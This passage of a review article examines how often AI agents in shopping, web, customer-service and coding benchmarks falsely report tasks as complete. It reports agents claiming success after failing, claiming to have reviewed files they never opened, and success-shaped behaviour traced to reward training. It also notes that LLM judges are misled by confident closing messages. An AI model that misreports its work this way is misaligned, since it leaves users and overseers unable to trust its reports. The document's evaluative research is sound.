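When agents failed a task in the imitation of Amazon, they still claimed success 65.2 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any app, compared with 94.5 percent for Spotify. The study suggests that failures are harder to overlook in shopping tasks because these require a definite change, such as placing an order. The lower rate is mildly encouraging for shoppers but still too high to be reassuring.

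### Web pages that respond differently

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the work of a consumer web agent than those two benchmarks, which don't involve clicking through websites. It has 149 tasks on ten generated, working websites, including a shop, a food delivery service and a restaurant reservation system. The agents received screenshots and the page's code, and ended a run by sending DONE or FAIL. Scripts then checked the state of the page.

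Each task ran on the ordinary site and on six altered versions. Two made the page harder to read, by moving elements around or cluttering the code. Two others interrupted the agent's actions, with pop-up windows or by making clicks and typing fail at random 35 percent of the time. The last two required a double click where a single click would normally do, and only one of them showed a notice explaining the change.

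The unannounced double click lowered scores the most. On average, the eight models passed 54.3 percent of the checkpoints within tasks on the ordinary sites and 26.2 percent on the double-click version. Computer science students passed every checkpoint on both, so the tasks were still possible. When the click rules changed, claims of success fell much less than actual successes, and the number of tasks reported as done reached 5.3 times the number completed.

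At 5.3 claimed successes per completed task, at least 81 percent of the claims were false, since true claims can't outnumber completed tasks. But 5.3 is the highest ratio that Bai and colleagues report, not a typical one, and the ratio can rise simply because successes become rare. Both 16 claims with 3 successes and 159 claims with 30 successes would produce a ratio of about 5.3.

Real shops don't usually require a double click, so an unaltered site is a better guide to ordinary errands. The agents also claimed more successes than they achieved there, though by a smaller margin. The altered version is still useful because it isolates a likely cause of false claims on real sites, which is that an agent treats a visible response as proof that its action worked. A single click on the altered site only highlighted the item, much as clicking "Add to cart" before choosing a size may change something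 on the page without adding the shirt.

Declining to start an impossible task is a different skill from reporting a failure accurately. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 tasks by removing a tool that each one needed, then told nine models to judge, before starting, whether each task was possible. The models' average rates of wrongly going ahead ranged from 23.5 to 73.9 percent. These rates don't measure false claims of success, because an agent that goes ahead may still admit later that it failed. A tester who sends an agent to book a table at a full restaurant should record what it reports at the end, even if it ought to have stopped sooner.

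### Files that the agents never opened

An agent may also do part of a long job and report that it did all of it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with five review jobs, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and checking a payments service before release. The files could all fit in every model's working memory at once. The researchers did not break any tools or hide any files, and they asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

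Each run's log records which text reached the agent. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this very lenient test, the agent missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 percent). A language model then read the agent's final message, its saved report and the list of missed files, and classified what the agent had told the user.

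The agent explicitly claimed to have read everything in 409 of the incomplete reviews (52.8 percent), didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. The paper counts the first two groups together and calls 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews "misleading". That fairly describes the effect on a reader, but only the first group contains false claims of completion, because saying nothing about coverage isn't a claim. The distinction matters most for Grok-4.6, which made an explicit false claim in 9.8 percent of its incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in 65.9 percent.

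The false claims also concealed errors in the work. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues used larger collections of files, with evidence spread across several files, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews and probably exaggerate how often an agent would misreport a short errand. The rates are a better guide to a request such as "check every shop in town for this lamp", where a user would have trouble noticing that the agent had skipped a few.

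### Reports from ordinary coding work

Researchers choose benchmark tasks, which may be harder or less clear than the work people give agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided that problem by sampling real conversations between programmers and their agents. They took one report from each session and compared its claims with what the agent did and the results it received. Of 435 reports about work, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

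That percentage also uses a different total, because it is a share of all reports, including those on successful work. A long report with one wrong detail counts as much as one that falsely says the task was finished. A rate of 37 percent therefore doesn't mean that the agents falsely reported 37 percent of their tasks as done.

The individual cases are more useful for understanding shopping agents. In one, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent them to a branch in the main repository when the programmer's request was tied to a different one. The agent had done the work but put it in the wrong place, which may also be what happened with The Verge's five lamps. Yang and colleagues classified 339 disputed claims, and in 56 of them the agent took a real intermediate step as proof of the final result, as a shopping agent would if it took a click as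 proof of a purchase.

When a user objected to a false report and the agent conceded, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average. A programmer can sort out the problem in the same conversation, but a diner who arrives to find no reservation has to find another restaurant.

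### What developers report about their own models

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known problems at release. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its GPT-5.6 card among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 may not verify claims from subagents (helper agents that it assigns parts of a job) before passing them on.

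So both companies consider the problem worth looking for. But Smyth and colleagues don't repeat any scores from the cards, and a shopper couldn't learn from a category for coding work how often the same company's browser agent misreports what's in a cart. The percentages OpenAI published for Operator and ChatGPT agent measured how often they asked for confirmation, not how often they falsely claimed success. A shopper would need to know how many web errands were tested, how many failed, and how many of those failures the agent reported as done.

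Developers have also tried to train models not to make false claims of success. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI traced such claims by an earlier model, o3, to training that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. To reduce false claims, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models still claimed complete coverage in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs in the file reviews, so the training didn't solve the problem for long reviews. It may still have helped, but there was no untrained version to compare.

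### Live websites without the agent's message

Xue and colleagues introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 popular real websites, covering areas such as clothing, food, housing and travel. People judged each run from the task, the agent's actions and its screenshots. In the 2025 results, Operator completed 61.3 percent of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3 percent. Four other agents, including an older version of Claude Computer Use, scored between 28.0 and 30.7 percent. These scores are out of date, since OpenAI has withdrawn Operator and Anthropic has released several newer generations of Claude.

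The benchmark measures how often Operator failed on live sites, but not what it told the user when it failed. A failed run gets the same score whether the agent reports the failure or claims success. Some of the other agents didn't return a final message.

Errors with filters and sorting made up 57.7 percent of Operator's failures, and it often used the wrong price or date range. A user who sees a list of results has little reason to suspect such an error. ChatGPT agent made a similar mistake in The Verge's test when it filtered for vintage lamps after being asked for "vintage-style" ones. Xue and colleagues also include missing steps as a category of failure, such as filling in a form but never clicking "Submit".

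Even this benchmark is easier than the open web in some respects. Xue and colleagues started each agent on the right website, told it not to use Google Search, and left out sites with strong bot protection, which several of the journalists ran into.

### How well language models judge the outcome

Checking hundreds of runs by hand is slow, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tests five such judges on the customer service runs, with several sets of instructions, and finds that none does well.

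The test measures how well a judge separates false reports from real successes. The score is the probability that, given one of each chosen at random, the judge rates the false report as the more likely failure. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best judge scored 0.64. Giving it the full task specification didn't help, with a score of 0.632.

The judges made mistakes partly because confident closing messages misled them. Four of the five judges, including the best one, did at least slightly better when they couldn't see the closing message. The judges also consistently rated admitted failures as worse than false reports of success, although the agent had failed in both cases. A monitoring system built on such a judge would mostly catch failures that the agent had already admitted.

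The judges did no better on AppWorld, where there was no closing message to mislead them. They tended to take a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up and changed nothing.

Reviewing the 10 percent of customer service runs that the best judge rated most suspicious would find 13 percent of the false reports, compared with 10 percent if the runs were picked at random. A simple program trained on word patterns found 72 percent, although half of its alarms were wrong. The program could not be used for shopping as is, because it did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Training it on shopping errands would take perhaps 50 to 100 examples each of false reports and real successes, and someone would first have to verify them by checking the carts.

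Judges that use the evidence do better. Xue and colleagues built one for live websites that picks out important screenshots and leaves out the agent's final message. Its verdicts matched people's on 85.7 percent of runs, compared with 78.7 percent for an older method that used the same underlying model but included the message.

Agreement of about 85 percent can still hide many errors on individual tasks. For Operator, the judge agreed with people 83.7 percent of the time and gave an overall success rate of 58.3 percent, close to the human figure of 61.3 percent. Those figures imply that the judge passed about 20 of Operator's 116 failures and failed about 29 of its 184 successes. These errors largely cancel out in the overall success rate, but someone using the judge to find false completion claims would miss about 20 failures and waste time checking about 29 successes.

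The best results come from Yang and colleagues, who had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a coding report with the record of the work. The model found 59.71 percent of the unfaithful claims the researchers had identified when it was simply asked to look for them, and 86.98 percent when it was guided by a list of common errors. With the list, about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than the judges in the customer service study and had a different task, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement over those judges came from the better model.

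All of these judges depend on the records they receive. A coding log usually contains the test result or failed upload that contradicts the agent's report, but a shopping agent's log may contain nothing about the user's own cart, so a judge can't tell from it that the cart is empty. For a large field test, it makes sense to do as Smyth and colleagues did and establish what happened without a language model, using one only to interpret the agent's wording.

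### Benchmarks beside field reports

| | Benchmarks | Field reports |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Mostly simulated customers, generated websites or collections of files; Online-Mind2Web uses live sites | Live shops and restaurants, with logins, anti-bot checks and changing stock |
| Known outcome | Checked for every run, usually by a program | Known only where the tester looked, which was seldom for bookings |
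| Task choice | Fixed in advance, but sometimes designed to cause failures | Chosen by the reviewer, with surprising results more likely to reach print |
| Product version | Named models, often in software the researchers supplied | The product that people could use, often changed or withdrawn since |
| Real money | None in the studies of false claims | Sometimes, though the reviewer often made the payment |

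Benchmarks are much stronger evidence than The Verge's empty cart that false completion claims are common. The cart was one incident with a new product and could have been a fluke, but the benchmarks found hundreds of cases across models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, in tasks as different as refunds and code review.

The benchmarks also support several explanations that field testers could only guess at. The agents in Bai and colleagues' experiment got stuck in loops like the ones reviewers described, and 58.4 percent of runs on the ordinary sites contained the same action twice or more in a row. When the click rules changed, the share rose to about 96 percent, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. In the incomplete file reviews, as in the Atlas test that produced 12 contacts from 164 emails, the agent stopped early on a tedious job.

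Field reports are better evidence than benchmarks about particular products, because the developer's instructions, the browser and the confirmation step can all affect what an agent reports. A benchmark that connects the same model to different software may leave these out. Smyth and colleagues reduced this problem by running eight of their twelve models in the companies' own coding products. A similar study of consumer web agents would be more useful to shoppers than another test of the models alone.

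### The wrong cart and the saved card

The benchmarks can't confirm the most likely explanation for the empty Etsy cart, because they don't give the user a separate browser. In the customer service tasks, the agent and the scoring program use the same database. In StressWeb, the scripts inspect the page that the agent was using, so an item in the agent's cart counts as delivered, and the user has no separate cart to check.

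Online-Mind2Web has the same limitation, even though it uses real websites. Operator worked in OpenAI's remote browser, and the scorers saw screenshots from that browser. If the screenshots had shown five suitable lamps in a guest cart, the scorers would probably have passed the task. The Verge's reporter found the problem by opening Etsy on another computer, a check the benchmark didn't include.

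Researchers could use a generated shopping site, instead of a real shop, to measure how often agents describe a guest cart as the user's own. The site would keep guest carts separate from account carts, and a script would check the account after the agent reported success. Researchers would run the task both with and without a login.

A benchmark can partly test how agents use saved cards. AppWorld's imitation of Amazon stores payment cards, so a program could detect an order nobody requested. But as the egg example shows, a study of false claims might not identify the order as unrequested. A simulated card also has no bank behind it and can't reproduce the fraud alerts that interrupted Dentsu's orders, or the payment to Perplexity for toothpaste that Walmart had already sold out of.

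### Applying the rates to shopping

Combining a false-claim rate from one of these studies with a shopping agent's success rate would establish little, because the result depends heavily on which study's rate is used. Operator succeeded on 61.3 percent of tasks on live websites. If it had reported failures as done at the telecom rate of 3 percent, about 2 percent of its success claims would have been false. That figure would be about 23 percent at the retail rate of 47 percent, and about 32 percent at the AppWorld rate of 75.8 percent. A user might reasonably accept the claims of an agent that is wrong 2 percent of the time, but check every claim from one that is wrong 32 percent of the time.

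The retail rate is a less natural choice than it looks, because the retail tasks resemble a consumer web agent's work mostly in subject. The agent in those tasks worked for the shop and used tools that changed the shop's records directly. A consumer web agent works from outside and has to tell from the page whether its click had any effect, so it may miss failures that the shop's own agent would see at once. But a website often displays the cart or an order number, which gives a careful agent a good chance to check.

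The failures differ as well. A customer service agent may fail because it misapplies the airline's refund policy, and a coding agent because it stops reading halfway through a long set of files. A shopping agent is more likely to run into a blocked login or a sold-out product, or to overlook a required field. An agent could reliably report that it can't log in but often miss an unselected shirt size. Its overall rate of false success claims would then depend on how often each problem came up.

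StressWeb is the closest match, since its agents click through a shop and a restaurant reservation system. But Bai and colleagues report claimed and actual successes by model and by type of alteration, pooling those two websites with eight others, so the figures are mostly not about shopping. The retail tasks in tau2-bench are about shopping but don't involve using a website.
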